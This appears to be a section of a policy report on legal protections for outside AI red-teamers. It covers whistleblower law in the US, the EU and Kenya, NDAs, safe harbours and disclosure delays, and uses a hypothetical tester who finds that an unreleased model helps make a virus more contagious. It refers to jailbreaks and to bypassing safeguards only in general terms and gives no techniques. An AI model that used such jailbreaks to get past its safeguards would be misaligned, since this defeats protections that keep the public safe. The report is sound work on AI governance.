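A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections for employees. It would also restrict state regulation for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The effect of this restriction on SB 53's whistleblower rules is unclear. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

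### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is the most favourable of the five texts to freelancers. It protects self-employed people, volunteers and people who work for a company's suppliers, as long as they learned of the breach through their work. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, people may report a breach to the authorities without telling the company first. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a confidential channel for such reports. The directive also lets people go public if they have reported to the authorities and no appropriate action follows within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the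 public. No contract can waive these rights, and people may reveal a trade secret if they reasonably believe it is necessary to expose the breach.

The main limitation is again that her report must concern a breach. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it largely exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so a planned launch in the EU may be enough. A model that the developer planned to use only internally, or sell only in the United States, would be much harder to report under the directive.

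### A danger found before release

Suppose a large Californian developer hires a freelance virologist to test an unreleased model, pays her by the hour and has her sign an NDA. She finds that the model gives accurate help with making a virus more contagious. When she reports this, the staff tell her the launch will go ahead in three weeks with no changes.

The tester can ask in writing for someone more senior to review the decision, and she should see a lawyer before telling anyone outside the company. Her other options depend on where she lives.

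**In California**, she can report to the state attorney general or a federal agency. Her report should explain which law she thinks the developer is breaking. If the developer has promised in its published framework not to release a model with this ability without certain safeguards, she can argue that the launch would breach SB 53. This gives her a reasonable claim to trade-secret immunity, although the breach hasn't happened yet. If she believes the company is misleading investors about the danger, she can also contact the SEC. An employee on the developer's safety team would be protected against retaliation for making the same report, but the virologist probably wouldn't be. She has no clear legal protection if she tells a journalist or a member of Congress.

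**In Germany**, she can report to the AI Office or to the external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice if the developer plans to release the model in the EU. Waiting three months for an answer would be pointless because the launch is three weeks away, so she may be able to go to a newspaper on the ground of imminent danger. She should reveal only what is needed to expose the breach, which doesn't include her prompts or the model's instructions.

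Her position is less secure than the directive suggests. Directives take effect between private parties mainly through national law, and it is unclear how fully Germany's 2023 whistleblower statute covers the AI Act. The NDA may also require disputes to be heard in an American court, which might not apply European law, so she could face an expensive lawsuit in San Francisco even if she won in Munich.

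**In Kenya**, a tester's best option is probably to report to an American official. The trade-secret immunity has no nationality or residence requirement, so she can report confidentially to the California attorney general. The SEC rule likewise protects any individual. She could also alert the AI Office to a planned European launch, though an EU country's law may not protect her in Nairobi.

A Kenyan tester takes a greater risk by reporting to Kenyan officials than to American ones, because she may have less legal protection. The American immunity covers reports to "Federal, State, or local" officials, which almost certainly means American officials only. Kenya's existing protections mainly concern corruption. Its lawmakers have debated a general whistleblower law for years, and it is unclear whether one is in force.

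Even a protected report may achieve little. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that state agencies need more technical expertise. The AI Office has stronger powers over a model sold in the EU, but it would have to act within three weeks to affect this launch.

### The arguments over secrecy

Developers have serious reasons for strict NDAs. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it, while usually only the developer can fix the model. Details of safeguards also help attackers. Someone who knows what a classifier screens for can focus on what it misses and practise before the model is released.

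Unreleased models are also trade secrets. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and making outsiders sign an NDA is an obvious one. Ahmad and colleagues say that concerns about intellectual property may make external red teaming impractical and employees a better choice. If testers could publish whatever they liked, developers might invite fewer of them, and the public would lose some outside scrutiny.

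Critics object that NDAs let the developer alone decide what the public learns. Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer "might choose to disclose" about its testing, including the versions tested and selected examples that influenced its decisions. A system card could therefore mislead readers without containing a false sentence, by describing several faults that the developer fixed and omitting a serious one that it didn't. The tester who found the omitted fault might be the only outsider who knew about it, and her NDA would stop her from disclosing it.

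SB 53 partly remedies this by forbidding large developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Employees can report such statements to the authorities but have no express right to correct them in public. The law wouldn't help with a system card that was misleading about other problems, such as racist answers.

Gillespie and colleagues add that what little the public knows about red teaming comes from Silicon Valley's promotional material. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in an open letter, writing that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A freelancer who loses a few thousand dollars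 of work is unlikely to get as much press attention.

The critics' best answer to the information-hazard argument is that a tester can give a warning without revealing the attack. She could say only that a system card omits a serious biology flaw she reported two months before launch. Developers can reply that this still tells attackers that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. But attackers already assume that every model has jailbreaks, so a general statement probably helps them very little. A detailed one could help them much more, and a tester may not be able to tell which details matter.

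Developers also reasonably worry that a tester's account may be inaccurate, since she may not know about a safeguard the company added after she left. The company might be unable to rebut her without revealing how that safeguard works. Critics can answer that the developer may also be mistaken or biased about its own product, and that nobody outside can check.

The case for secrecy is therefore strong for prompts, harmful outputs and the workings of safeguards. It is weaker for general conclusions once a model is on sale, because its existence is no longer secret and anyone can study how it behaves. It is weakest for confidential reports to a competent authority, which don't help attackers unless the authority leaks them. The trade-secret immunity already covers such reports when they concern suspected violations of law, and there is no obvious reason to require more secrecy when they concern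 grave dangers.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people when they test a system, which is different from protecting them when they talk about it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. Longpre added in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that researchers fear losing the chance to work at these companies. The proposed remedy is for companies to adopt safe harbours voluntarily.

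Developers had made limited progress by February 2025, when *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it builds on the company's existing safe harbour for ordinary security research and on a 2022 US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law.

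A company that adopts the AI version of HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* promises to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The promise covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards as well as tests of its reliability. The company can't withdraw protection retroactively if it falls out with the researcher. According to *Safe Harbor*, companies also shouldn't decide on their own whether someone acted in good faith.

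Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, although the older safe harbour is on by default for every new programme. Opting in doesn't add any systems to a programme's scope. It is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour for its private bounty.

Even if Anthropic has a safe harbour, invited testers would benefit only modestly. They already have permission to attack the model but usually lack permission to describe the results. A safe harbour is more useful to uninvited researchers.

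### Disclosure after a delay

Developers could instead put an end date on part of the NDA. For example, a tester might be free to publish her conclusions 90 days after launch, but not her prompts or the harmful outputs. If the developer needed longer to fix a fault, it could ask an independent reviewer for an extension. Software companies already work with similar deadlines.

A delay would let testers correct a misleading system card while keeping launch plans secret. It wouldn't help the virologist, because her warning would come about three months after the public got the model. Some faults may also still be dangerous after 90 days, so it makes sense to release conclusions and attacks on different terms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have promised invited testers such a fixed date.

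### A named outside recipient

For urgent dangers, giving testers someone outside the company whom they may always contact would be more useful. The 2024 open letter asked companies to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 adopted part of this idea by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and brief the board every quarter. With such a channel, Labenz might not have had to search for a director, but the act requires it only for certain employees.

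The AI Office is the closest thing freelancers have to a named outside body they can report to, but it handles only breaches of the AI Act. Even without a new law, a developer could add a clause to its NDA that lets testers report a serious danger in confidence to a named public body, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The main drawback would be some staff time spent answering mistaken reports. Developers may already do this in private contracts, but none seems to have announced it for individual testers.

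### Anthropic's change for Glasswing partners

In May 2026, Anthropic loosened the confidentiality rules for organisations in Project Glasswing, the programme for finding software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. The original terms required partners to keep their findings within the programme. According to Quartz, the new terms let partners reveal their participation and share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, software maintainers or the public. Partners must still follow responsible-disclosure standards, which means allowing time for repairs and leaving out details that attackers could use.

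Anthropic said that the partners had pushed for the original secrecy because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if people knew they were involved. This supports the developers' claim that confidentiality can protect others too. But lawmakers and others argued that the secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, and encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take a similar approach.

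The change doesn't apply to individual red-teamers. Glasswing's partners have far more bargaining power than a freelancer and mostly look for flaws in software, whereas bounty testers look for flaws in Claude's safeguards. A bank can now warn a rival about a software bug that Mythos found, but a bounty participant still needs Anthropic's permission to warn OpenAI about a jailbreak that may work on both companies' models. Gottheimer's argument applies just as well to the bounty participant, at least for a private warning to a company that can fix the problem.
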